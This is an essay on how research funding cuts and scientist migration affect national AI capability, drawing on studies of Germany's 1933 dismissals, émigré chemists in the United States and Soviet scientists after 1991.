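# Research funding cuts, researcher migration and national AI capability

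## How research money and researchers affect a country's AI capability

AI research depends on a fairly small group of specialists, most of whom trained at universities. Those universities rely partly on public money, and in richer countries they staff many of their laboratories largely with people from abroad. A government that cuts research budgets, turns away foreign researchers or drives out its own may therefore weaken its country's position in AI and strengthen that of the countries that take those researchers in. Similar concerns predate AI. Germany dismissed its Jewish scientists in 1933, and historians and economists still debate how much that harmed the country. The concern returned in 2025, when the United States began to cut research grants and tighten its visa rules.

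National AI capability means a country's ability to build, run and use the strongest AI systems for civilian or military purposes. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring a very similar concept by the computing power a country can devote to AI and the number of leading models it has, in the newest and earlier generations. They propose a separate score for the share of both that the country controls, since a state that relies on foreign models or data centres can lose access to them. They have not yet calculated either score.

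A country can lead in research output, such as papers and patents, while trailing in AI capability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, Chinese institutions contributed to 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and American institutions to 7.3%. China also accounted for 74% of that year's AI patents, and the United States for 12%. Yet in 2025 American developers released 50 notable models and Chinese developers 30, on a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. But Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

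Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on that list, and academic institutions made only one on their own. So if research cuts and departures affect a country's AI capability, they must do so mainly through the ideas and people that universities pass on to companies, above all to the frontier labs, which train some of the world's strongest models.

AI capability has four main inputs: people, compute, capital and data. People design the models, find better ways to train them and turn them into something useful. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. It limits how large a model a developer can build and how many users the developer can serve. Capital pays for chips, electricity and salaries. Data are the examples from which models learn.

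Countries hold these inputs in very different proportions. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (The Next Web, 2026). The form of an input also matters, because a national supercomputer is not a substitute for a private training cluster (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). In Clancy and Naugle's model, growth stalls when any one input runs short. Building a skilled workforce at home is slow and expensive, but a country can also recruit skilled workers from abroad.

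### From a cut or a departure to lower capability

The most direct loss from a funding cut is the researcher's own work. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. Those whose narrow field suddenly lost at least 40% of its federal money published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers were disproportionately the basic, highly cited ones. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of the average. The paper counts come from PubMed, a biomedical database, so the 15% is only a rough guide to the effect in computer science.

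A gap in funding can also push people out of the country. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories that depended on a single grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research. When a renewed grant arrived more than 30 days late, the people it paid became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a rise of about 40%. About half of those who left American employment because of the delay appear to have emigrated. Among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the share appears to be about 70%. Professors, who have long contracts, kept their jobs, so the people a country loses this way are mostly young.

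When a researcher leaves, the students and colleagues who stay behind may lose a teacher or a collaborator. The best evidence from AI concerns professors who left for industry. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 211 full or partial departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and looked at the companies founded by students of those universities. A typical-sized rise (one standard deviation) in departures of tenured professors was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among students who graduated four to six years later, and those who did found companies raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation made no significant difference, presumably because those students had already learned from the professor. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning,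 the method behind today's leading models. Because these professors moved to companies, the field did not lose their own work, so the study isolates the effect of losing their teaching fairly well.

Researchers who emigrate also carry knowledge to the country that receives them. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States and went on publishing. A quarter had left within 15 years, as had between 20% and 30% of those with AI-related doctorates. The study used patent citations to measure who used the emigrants' work. American patent owners made about 70% of the citations to papers written before the emigrants left and about 50% of the citations to papers written afterwards. The destination country's share rose from 2% to 10%, and third countries presumably gained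 the rest of what the United States lost. Even for papers written after the move, American patent owners made about five times as many citations as those in the destination country.

The slowest effect is on companies' supply of trained people. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives the median time to complete a computing doctorate in 2024 as 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from the start of graduate school. A student who began a doctoral programme in autumn 2025 and takes the median time will finish in mid-2031. If a university cuts its intake this year, employers will therefore face most of the shortage in the 2030s, though they will have fewer master's graduates to hire sooner. Immigration policy matters as much as funding here, because 57.7%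 of the 2024 doctoral graduates held temporary visas.

These are all gross losses, and they are usually partly offset. A vacated post may go to a capable local researcher whom competition had kept out. Economists call the reverse effect, in which newcomers displace locals, crowding out. Companies may also fund research that the state has dropped. The extent of this replacement varies from case to case, which explains much of the disagreement in the historical literature.

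### Stock and flow

A country's AI capability depends on its stock of researchers, which is the number in the country at a given time. News reports tend to follow conspicuous examples of the flow, which is the number who enter or leave over a period, such as a famous scientist's resignation. The stock can grow even while famous scientists are leaving.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers. Each year 10% of them leave, retire or change profession, and 100 new ones arrive, so the total stays the same. The total would fall if yearly arrivals dropped to 70 and stayed there, or if an extra 100 researchers left at once while arrivals stayed at 100.

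| Years later | Intake falls to 70 a year | 100 leave once, intake stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1 | 970 | 910 |
| 2 | 943 | 919 |
| 3 | 919 | 927 |
| 5 | 877 | 941 |
| 10 | 805 | 965 |
| Eventually | 700 | 1,000 |

Each year's total is 90% of the previous year's plus the new arrivals. It levels off when the 10% who leave equal the number who arrive, which happens at 1,000 people for an intake of 100 and 700 for an intake of 70. The walkout causes the larger loss for the first two years, but by the third year the fall in arrivals has overtaken it. The country makes up the walkout without doing anything, but will not recover from the lower intake unless arrivals rise again.

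The arithmetic gives every researcher equal weight, although some contribute more than others. If the 100 who left included the ten best supervisors in the country, the second column would overstate the country's capability. The arithmetic also holds the leaving rate at 10%, but people may well leave faster once they see their field shrinking.

A country can have many AI researchers while attracting far fewer new ones than before, as the United States does now. Stanford HAI counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors there, more than four times as many as in India, the next country on its list. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Arrivals still slightly exceeded departures in 2025. The data leave out researchers in China, the main rival of the United States, so they can't be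 used to compare the two countries' totals.

### What the measures leave out

Nobody measures national AI capability directly, year by year, so studies of cuts and migration use indirect measures. One is authorship at a selective conference, which identifies able researchers and shows where they work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* uses only NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and assigns each author to the country of their first degree, whatever their nationality. Such a sample misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret, and they may be the ones who matter most. Stanford HAI found that companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing.

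Counts of all AI papers can differ widely even when they use the same database. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives China 33.1% of AI papers in 2024, nearly twice Stanford HAI's 17.8%, although both use OpenAlex. Most of the gap seems to come from how they treat papers whose country of origin is unknown. Stanford HAI includes these papers in its total, where they made up 39% that year, while Hung leaves them out. Excluding them from Stanford HAI's figures raises China's share to about 29%.

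Surveys of researchers' intentions provide early evidence about migration. The US government asks new doctorate holders whether they plan to stay, and their answers agree reasonably well with the departures that Shvadron and colleagues later observed. Stated intentions are therefore somewhat informative in ordinary times, but they may not be in a year of alarm. *Existential dread* (2026), a survey of physics students and faculty on changes in American federal funding, found that roughly half of respondents said faculty in their department were experiencing or anticipating cuts, a figure that does not separate lost grants from feared losses. Surveys that contact people again years later tend to miss those who have moved abroad, who are the least likely to reply.

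Visa and enrolment records count people instead of plans, but some visa holders never use their visas, and neither kind of record includes students who decided not to apply or citizens who took jobs abroad. Records of completed degrees are more thorough but come much later. The NCSES doctorate survey is a full census, which covered 58,131 people in its 2024 round, but it counts students as they finish, so a collapse in admissions in 2025 would hardly show in it before 2030.

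Counting lost grants can overstate or understate the damage from funding cuts. After the cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, researchers' total funding fell by 14%, less than their federal funding did, because private funders replaced part of the loss. A count of lost federal grants would have exaggerated the damage. The laboratories in Tham and colleagues' study had all won renewal, so a count of lost grants would have shown none of the damage.

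Patent counts are probably the worst of these measures. In Babina and colleagues' data, a federal cut roughly doubled a researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent. But the extra patents drew fewer citations and more often belonged to private firms, sometimes the same firms that were now paying for the research. A government that judged the cut by patent counts would have considered it a success. National totals can mislead in the same way. The United States accounts for 12% of new AI patents but receives 52% of all citations to AI patents.

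### Telling cause from coincidence

Even when good measures show that research declined after a cut, the cut may not have caused the decline. Governments often cut research during a recession or a political upheaval, which would have hurt science anyway. People who leave also differ from people who stay. Shvadron and colleagues found that graduates who remained in the United States did somewhat better work in their first five years than those who left, but could not fully rule out either that stronger graduates stay or that working in the United States makes graduates stronger.

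Natural experiments are therefore valuable. In a natural experiment, an event affects some groups and spares similar ones for reasons unrelated to their work, so comparing the groups shows the event's effect. Tham and colleagues compared laboratories that had all won grant renewals, some of which received the money late. If missing money drove people out, a delay should not have affected laboratories that had a second large grant, and it didn't. Babina and colleagues compared researchers in the same department in the same year, some of whom worked in fields that had lost funding, and confirmed that the two groups had followed parallel trends before the cut.

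The effect of professors' departures is harder to isolate, because professors choose when to leave and may leave universities that are already in decline. Gofman and Jin therefore looked at other software companies founded by students of the same universities, and found no drop there. *Science under Threat?* (2026) uses the fact that the American cuts of 2025 affected universities at different times. It dates the first hiring freeze, layoff or reduction in doctoral admissions at each of 53 universities and compares the same economists' papers before and after that date.

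These designs are credible but limited in what they can show. They measure papers, jobs and start-ups, so the link from those outcomes to weaker AI systems remains an inference. Comparing two groups also does not give a national total. If the spared laboratories hire the people whom the others let go, the gap between the groups exaggerates the country's loss. And when a cut or a visa rule affects every laboratory at once, there is no spared group at home to compare with.

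## Germany's dismissal of its scientists in 1933

Germany led the world in several sciences in the early twentieth century. Researchers at its universities won 27% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and 42% of those in chemistry between 1910 and 1940, a larger share than any other country's, according to *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2008). In 1933 the new Nazi government began to expel many of the universities' researchers. The dismissals are an unusually good natural experiment because the government chose people for their ancestry and politics, not the quality of their work, and because some departments lost many researchers while others lost none.

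### The law and the people it removed

The government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power. Most German professors were civil servants, and further orders extended the law to university staff who were not. Paragraph 3 forced out staff "not of Aryan descent". One Jewish grandparent was enough, so the rule also applied to baptised Christians with Jewish ancestry. Paragraph 4 allowed the government to dismiss people whose political past made their loyalty doubtful, and a decree expelled all members of the Communist Party.

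At first the law spared Jewish civil servants who had held office since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it. The Reich citizenship laws of 1935 ended those exemptions, and after Germany annexed Austria in 1938 the dismissals spread to Austrian universities. Some exempt scientists had already resigned, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber.

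A 1937 count, which Waldinger considers careful, gives 1,111 dismissals from German universities in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of their researchers. Jews made up about 0.7% of the German population. Waldinger's own count puts the losses over those two years at 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians. Including later dismissals and covering fewer universities raises the figure for chemists to as much as 24%.

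These percentages understate the loss, because the dismissed scientists were better than average. The dismissed physicists had written about 39% of their field's papers in leading journals, weighted by later citations. For the mathematicians, the share was 47% (Waldinger, 2010, *Quality Matters*). They were also seven years younger on average than the colleagues who kept their posts. The dismissed chemists were closer to the average of their field.

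Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centres of mathematics, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 40% of its physicists, but no chemists. Berlin lost 5 of its 13 mathematicians, and Munich and Hamburg lost none. At a banquet in 1934, the education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more."

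### Students and colleagues

Waldinger used this unevenness to study how the dismissals affected doctoral students. He followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities up to 1938, some of whom had careers that lasted into the 1980s. He rated each of the 33 departments by how often other researchers cited the papers its professors published from 1925 to 1932. The dismissals cut Göttingen's rating by more than half but raised Kiel's, because the two mathematicians Kiel lost had weaker records than the three who stayed.

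Waldinger compared each department's students before and after 1933, and set the change against the change in departments that had lost no scientists. Comparing Göttingen's graduates directly with Kiel's would mostly have shown where the better students applied. A drop of one standard deviation in a department's quality cut a student's chance of publishing the thesis in a leading journal by about 13 percentage points, against an average of 24%. It cut the chance of ever becoming a full professor by about 10 percentage points, against an average of 19%, and reduced lifetime citations by about six, against an average of 11. Leaving out all the Jewish students did not change the result, so persecution of the students themselves does not explain it.

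Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the students of highly cited professors suffered most. But Waldinger's main measure is the average quality of the whole department, so it doesn't separate the loss of a student's own supervisor from the loss of other teachers there. Students had little chance of keeping in touch with their professors, because most of those dismissed emigrated almost immediately.

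Waldinger's 2008 study found that the professors who stayed behind published about as much whether or not they had lost colleagues. He tracked the publications of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. The number and eminence of the colleagues lost made no clear difference, and the result was much the same when he looked only at colleagues in the same specialism, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department. The average physicist published 0.5 papers a year in leading journals, and he could rule out, with 95% confidence, that one more colleague in the same specialism added more than 0.04 papers a year.

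A finding of no effect can result from two effects that cancel out. The remaining professors may have lost useful conversation but worked harder because so many chairs were now free. Waldinger found no change in how likely scientists in the affected departments were to hold a chair, which makes that explanation less likely.

The better explanation is that professors seldom depended on colleagues in their own department. Only 3% to 5% of papers in the three subjects had two authors from the same department. Professors' collaborators worked elsewhere, and losing one of average quality made a physicist 12.5% less productive and a chemist 16.5%. Productivity fell only if the two had written together in the last few years before the dismissals, but it fell even for papers in which the lost co-author would have had no part. The finding about co-authors deserves a little less weight than the others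 because it comes from the 2008 draft, and the abstract of the published article, Waldinger (2012), *Peer effects in science*, mentions only the lack of any effect on local colleagues, even when the scientists dismissed were of very high quality.

According to another abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, which connects the two results, young researchers depend on their own department because they don't yet belong to a professional network outside it. An established professor in 1934 could still write to colleagues in Leipzig or Copenhagen, but a student in Göttingen needed someone in his department to suggest a problem, explain the methods and later recommend him for a job.

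### Why the departments did not recover

If the remaining professors kept publishing as before, a department should have recovered once it filled its empty posts, but filling them took years. The law had formally placed the dismissed professors in retirement, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same chair. Some of the dismissed professors refused to give up their pension rights because they hoped the Nazis would soon fall. In November 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of about 100 chairs stood empty, when two or three would have been normal.

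The dismissals harmed German science even after the vacant posts were filled. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared their effects with those of the Allied bombing in the Second World War, which destroyed buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not last.

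This is consistent with the finding about colleagues. A department's total output can fall even when nobody who stays becomes less productive, because it loses what the dismissed scientists would have written. Once it has refilled their posts, its output depends on the people it hired. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) attribute the persistent decline to weaker appointments. Presumably the best candidates wanted to work with the scientists who had left, and those who stayed were worse at choosing successors.

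Steady arrivals do not always make up for a mass departure, although they do in a simple stock-and-flow calculation. Germany eventually filled the vacant posts, but with less able scientists, so its research did not recover even though the headcount did.

The result may not apply more widely, for two reasons. The study compares departments with one another, so if strong scientists who would once have gone to Göttingen went to Munich instead, Göttingen's decline overstates Germany's. Much of the science of the 1930s also needed little equipment. A mathematician could work in a bombed city with paper and a borrowed room, so the small effect of the bombing is weak evidence about a field that depends on expensive machines.

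### Finding work abroad

The dismissed scientists had to look for new posts during the Depression. William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, founded the Academic Assistance Council to help them in April 1933, the same month as the law. Americans set up the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Scholars that year. The Committee offered universities part of a refugee's salary for a limited time, and the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, often matched it, so universities short of money could hire foreign professors at little cost. The Foundation also helped to publish the *List of Displaced German Scholars* in 1936, a catalogue of about 1,650 names for possible employers.

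The most famous scientists mostly did without this help because their reputations were enough. Several of them, including Albert Einstein and the physicist Eugene Wigner, used their own contacts to place lesser-known colleagues. The new Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton attracted many of the scholars who had fled Göttingen and other universities, according to Undark's *A Math Lesson From Hitler's Germany*.

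Older and less renowned scholars had a much harder time. Moser and colleagues traced the 93 chemists whom German and Austrian universities dismissed between 1933 and 1941. Twenty-six found professional work in the United States and 26 in Britain, and most of the others went to countries such as Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland. Those who reached the United States were on average 45 years old in 1933, about four years younger than the rest. Most of the scientists who never left Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

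American employers turned many refugees away because they were Jewish. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, whom many regard as the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Universities were more willing to accept biochemists and physical chemists than organic chemists, apparently because Americans were weaker in the first two fields and had fewer incumbents to protect. Even scientists with offers needed visas, which were limited by the immigration quotas of the 1920s and required sworn guarantees of support from relatives in America. Once war broke out, the guarantees had to include large cash deposits, and barely 10% of the Jews on the waiting lists could qualify.

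Britain sometimes had first choice of the dismissed scientists, because it was closer than the United States and Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent of them. Arnold Weissberger moved to the United States only after he had failed to find a university post in Britain, where someone had judged him "unsuitable for industry". He then had a distinguished career in industry at Eastman Kodak in Rochester. Gertrud Kornfeld, a photochemist, also failed to find a post in England. She went to Vienna on a fellowship from an association of American university women, then moved to the United States and eventually joined Kodak too.

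### The gain to American chemistry

Moser and colleagues studied the refugees' effect on American invention in chemistry, because chemists patent much of what they discover. They sorted chemical inventions into the 166 US Patent Office technology classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented between 1920 and 1970. Sixty of these classes included at least one patent by an émigré to the United States. They compared these with the other 106, in which only other German chemists had patented, by counting patents by American inventors in each class, excluding the émigrés' own.

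| Patents by American inventors, per class and year | Before the dismissals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 |
| Classes with patents only by other German chemists | 218 | 249 |

Moser and colleagues put the gain at 75 patents per class per year, or 31%, after adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements between companies to pool patents. The gain was larger in classes where the émigrés had patented more. It was about 17 patents a year in classes with a single émigré patent, too few to distinguish from chance, and about 130 in classes with three or more.

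But the émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Their patent classes were on average four years younger than the others, and young technologies often grow faster. Moser and colleagues therefore ran a second test based on the fields in which all the dismissed chemists, wherever they later went, had patented before 1933. Chemists in Germany in the 1920s could not have foreseen which fields would grow in America after 1933. This test gave a larger effect, of 71%, which fits accounts that prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising fields.

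The main weakness of the 31% estimate is that these fields may already have been growing faster before the refugees came. Allowing each class to continue along its own earlier trend made many of the single-year estimates statistically insignificant, and it also shrank the estimates in the test based on the chemists' old fields. There was still clear evidence of some effect, but its size is less certain than it looks when given as a single figure.

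The increase in patents is also very large for so few people. Only 13 of the 26 émigré professors held any American patents, and 75 extra patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, though that total counts some patents more than once because they belong to several classes. Thirteen chemists can hardly have caused all of that alone. The professors were part of a wider movement that included students, assistants and industrial chemists, and Moser and colleagues found that the younger refugees patented in the same fields. It seems safer to credit the increase to the whole migration.

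The extra patents came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields. About 58 more Americans a year entered each émigré class than would otherwise have done so, an increase of 35%, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. So the refugees seem to have brought new people into chemistry instead of drawing them away from neighbouring fields. Established American inventors who had worked mostly in the émigrés' fields before 1933 patented afterwards at about the same rate as those who had worked elsewhere, and some of the estimates show a slight decline. By contrast, Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after 1991 crowded established Americans out of the journals.

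Some of the newcomers worked directly with the refugees. Forty-seven people shared a patent with an émigré professor. Together they had eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards. More than four fifths of the later patents fell only in the émigrés' fields. They produced most of those patents alone or with people other than the émigrés. Across all the émigré classes, the gain did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s, when the average émigré professor was close to retirement.

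This matches what happened in Germany, where the dismissals had little effect on the professors who stayed but did affect students. On both sides of the Atlantic, the expelled scientists mattered most to people early in their careers.

### Did the dismissals cost Germany the atomic bomb?

People often say that Hitler drove out the physicists who could have given him the atomic bomb. This combines two claims, that the refugees were essential to the American bomb and that Germany failed to build one because it had lost them.

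Moser and colleagues describe Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe as the core of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1939, Szilard helped draft Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Bethe led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, and Wigner's group designed the reactors that made plutonium. In Britain in 1940, two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their calculation turned the bomb from a remote possibility into a military project.

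Calling the refugees from Germany the "core" of the Manhattan Project somewhat overstates their role. The scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, was American, as were most of the staff, and Enrico Fermi, who led the building of the first reactor, had left Italy because of Italy's racial laws. Wigner and von Neumann had spent part of each year at Princeton since 1930, so they might have settled in the United States even without the dismissals. Nobody can estimate the refugees' share as Moser and colleagues did for chemistry, because the physicists' work was secret and seldom led to patents.

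The second claim is much weaker. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, more than five years after the law. Germany still had Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, and its army began a uranium programme in 1939, before the Manhattan Project existed. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who was scientific head of the American mission to investigate that programme, blamed its failure on Nazi interference in science and on the German physicists' own mistakes. Later historians, especially Mark Walker, have put more weight on a decision about resources. In early 1942 the army's weapons office concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. That June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who continued to support reactor research, but only on a modest scale.

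Germany doesn't seem to have decided against a full-scale bomb project out of ignorance of what a bomb required. A report for its weapons office in February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of explosive material, close to what American scientists had estimated a few months earlier. The American project went on to cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium. Germany, fighting on several fronts and short of labour and materials, would have struggled to match that even if every dismissed physicist had stayed.

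The dismissals may still have influenced the decision. The British and American governments took the bomb seriously partly because refugees who feared a German bomb kept pressing them to. Heisenberg and his colleagues did not press Speer in that way.

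## Russia's loss of scientists after 1991 and after 2022

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27% of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America. Soviet scientists left after 1991 mainly because the state had stopped paying them properly and no longer prevented them from going. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, describes how the state had funded research through block grants to institutes, without competitive grants, so scientists had few other sources of funding when the money ran out. Laboratories ran short of supplies and sometimes lost their water and telephone service. Scientists later remembered earning as little as $7 a month, and some went unpaid for a time.

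Many scientists gave up research altogether. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 35% in higher education and 31% in industrial laboratories, but by only 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the important basic research. Some of those who left emigrated, but estimates of how many vary too widely to be very useful. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (Ganguli, 2014) cites American census figures that suggest close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s.

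Of about 12,200 mathematicians active in the Soviet Union before its collapse, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for the mathematicians who stayed, and other researchers had cited their work far more often.

### Soviet mathematicians in American universities

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied what happened to American mathematicians whose fields Soviet émigrés entered. From 1936, Soviet mathematicians had published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian, and the authorities opened the letters they sent abroad. Mathematics therefore developed differently in the two countries. Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics, which was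 politically risky because the state concealed many figures. Hardly anyone foresaw the Soviet collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind.

After 1992, the émigrés wrote about 12% of the papers published in the United States in the ten most "Soviet" fields, but less than 4% in the ten most "American" ones. Borjas and Doran measured each American's exposure by correlating the spread of that person's pre-1990 papers across 63 fields with the spread of Soviet papers, where 0 meant no resemblance and 1 meant complete overlap. They then tested whether people with more overlap published less after 1992, allowing for each person's usual output and experience, and for the general trend.

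American mathematicians whose work overlapped more with Soviet research published less. Going from no overlap to complete overlap cut a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers that the average American published. But hardly any Americans had that much overlap. The average American thesis adviser's overlap, measured as a correlation, was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the whole period.

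The losses fell mostly on the most exposed quarter of mathematicians, and especially on the young. That quarter wrote about a fifth fewer papers that were among the top tenth by citations for their year. Complete overlap made a mathematician about 50% more likely to stop publishing in any given year, and nearly all of that effect came from people with less than ten years' experience. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institutions if their department later hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move. Some departments may have hired an émigré because a young American had already failed to get tenure, so the émigrés may not have caused all of those moves.

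The crowding out probably happened mainly because universities had a nearly fixed number of posts. American departments that awarded doctorates employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. In the leading 82 departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. People from the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe took 13% of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and unemployment among new American mathematics doctorates reached 12%. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet mathematicians to settle in American departments, and all refused.

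If a department can't add a post, hiring an émigré means that someone else doesn't get the job. That person is likely to be a young American who has not yet built a reputation and may then take a job with more teaching or go to work on Wall Street. Émigrés also compete with other researchers for limited journal space and readers' limited time.

After the collapse, Soviet mathematicians could compete for journal pages without emigrating, so Borjas and Doran compared 26 countries to see whether immigration itself mattered. The output of mathematicians who worked in Soviet fields fell more in countries that took in more émigrés, and also in countries whose mathematicians published mainly in international journals. Both immigration and competition for journal pages therefore seem to have mattered.

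These arrivals did little to increase the number of papers produced by American mathematics. From 1992 to 1999, established American mathematicians published about 600 fewer papers a year than expected from their earlier careers, while the émigrés added about 370. The remaining shortfall was small enough to be due to chance, as were the small gain in a longer comparison, up to 2008, and a slight rise in citations. These figures exclude the work displaced mathematicians did for their new employers.

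The Soviet émigrés' students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had a Soviet adviser, and students whose American advisers worked in Soviet fields published less than before. Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the net effect on students was negative.

The German chemists who fled to the United States in the 1930s had the opposite effect. American inventors entered their fields and patented more. Unlike journal articles, patents do not compete for a fixed number of pages, and chemical companies could create jobs if the work was profitable. AI may resemble chemistry in this respect while companies are expanding, but a university department with a frozen budget is closer to the mathematicians' case.

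### The ideas the émigrés brought

A country can gain from immigrants' knowledge even if they displace some of its own researchers. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, came from a community that had worked a lot on such problems. After 1990 the share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share going to papers written before the collapse rose to about 40% above its earlier trend.

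Those citations might have risen without any immigration, since Americans could now telephone Moscow or invite Russians to conferences. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, therefore compared papers from 1980 to 1990 by scientists who moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who did not. Ganguli matched 1,224 pairs by field, age of paper, the author's earlier record and American citations before the move. The count left out citations by the émigrés themselves and by papers with Russian co-authors.

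After the move, Americans cited the émigré's old papers more than the matching ones. The difference was only about 0.03 citations per paper per year, or one extra citation a year for every 33 papers. It is more substantial relative to the papers' earlier citations, since they were about 11 years old and had received only 1.3 American citations each. The gain appeared about two years after the move and faded a few years later. This measure misses anything an émigré taught colleagues that did not lead them to cite an old Soviet paper.

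The effect was strongest in the life sciences and chemistry. It was weaker in physics, perhaps because Russian physics institutes got internet access early and did not need émigrés to spread their work. In mathematics, Ganguli found no gain and, by some estimates, a loss.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Borjas and Doran found crowding out in mathematics, the same field where Ganguli found no sign that émigrés spread Soviet ideas. The studies also measured different effects, competition for jobs and the spread of ideas, and an American mathematician could learn a great deal from Soviet colleagues and still lose a job to one.

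### Five hundred dollars a scientist

Far more scientists stayed in the former Soviet Union than left, and a charity's emergency grants show how little money it took to keep some of them in research. In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million to science in the former Soviet republics and set up the International Science Foundation to distribute it. Its first programme paid scientists $500 each in cash, about a year's salary at the time. The programme reached more than 28,000 scientists, according to *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), so the payments totalled roughly $14 million.

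Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, so the foundation used simple eligibility rules instead of expert review. Applicants needed at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. They also had to promise to spend most of 1993 on their research, and they could not have earned more than $1,000 in 1992 or worked abroad for more than three months that year. Every applicant who met these conditions received the grant.

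The rule created a natural experiment. A Moscow physicist with two papers from 1992 and one from 1988 would have qualified, for example, but one whose earlier paper came out in 1987 would not. Ganguli compared scientists on either side of that cutoff, who had similar careers and publication records before the grants.

| Outcome | Scientists just below the cut-off | Estimated effect of receiving a grant |
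|---|---|---|
| Papers published, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers published, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Share still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

These effects are very large for a single payment of $500. Ganguli estimates the cost at about $100 per extra paper. The payment, worth a year's salary, may have kept scientists in research until the economy improved, and those who leave research for a few years find it hard to return.

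The exact size of the effect is doubtful. Many eligible scientists never applied, and Ganguli could not match everyone's records perfectly, so crossing the eligibility cut-off raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the grant itself, Ganguli had to scale up the difference between scientists just above and just below the cut-off almost sevenfold, which also scaled up any error. A simpler comparison of the two groups, whether or not their members received grants, gave an increase of about 20% in papers a year. The figures in the table come from a 2011 draft, but the 2017 version also reports that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cut-off and kept people in science.

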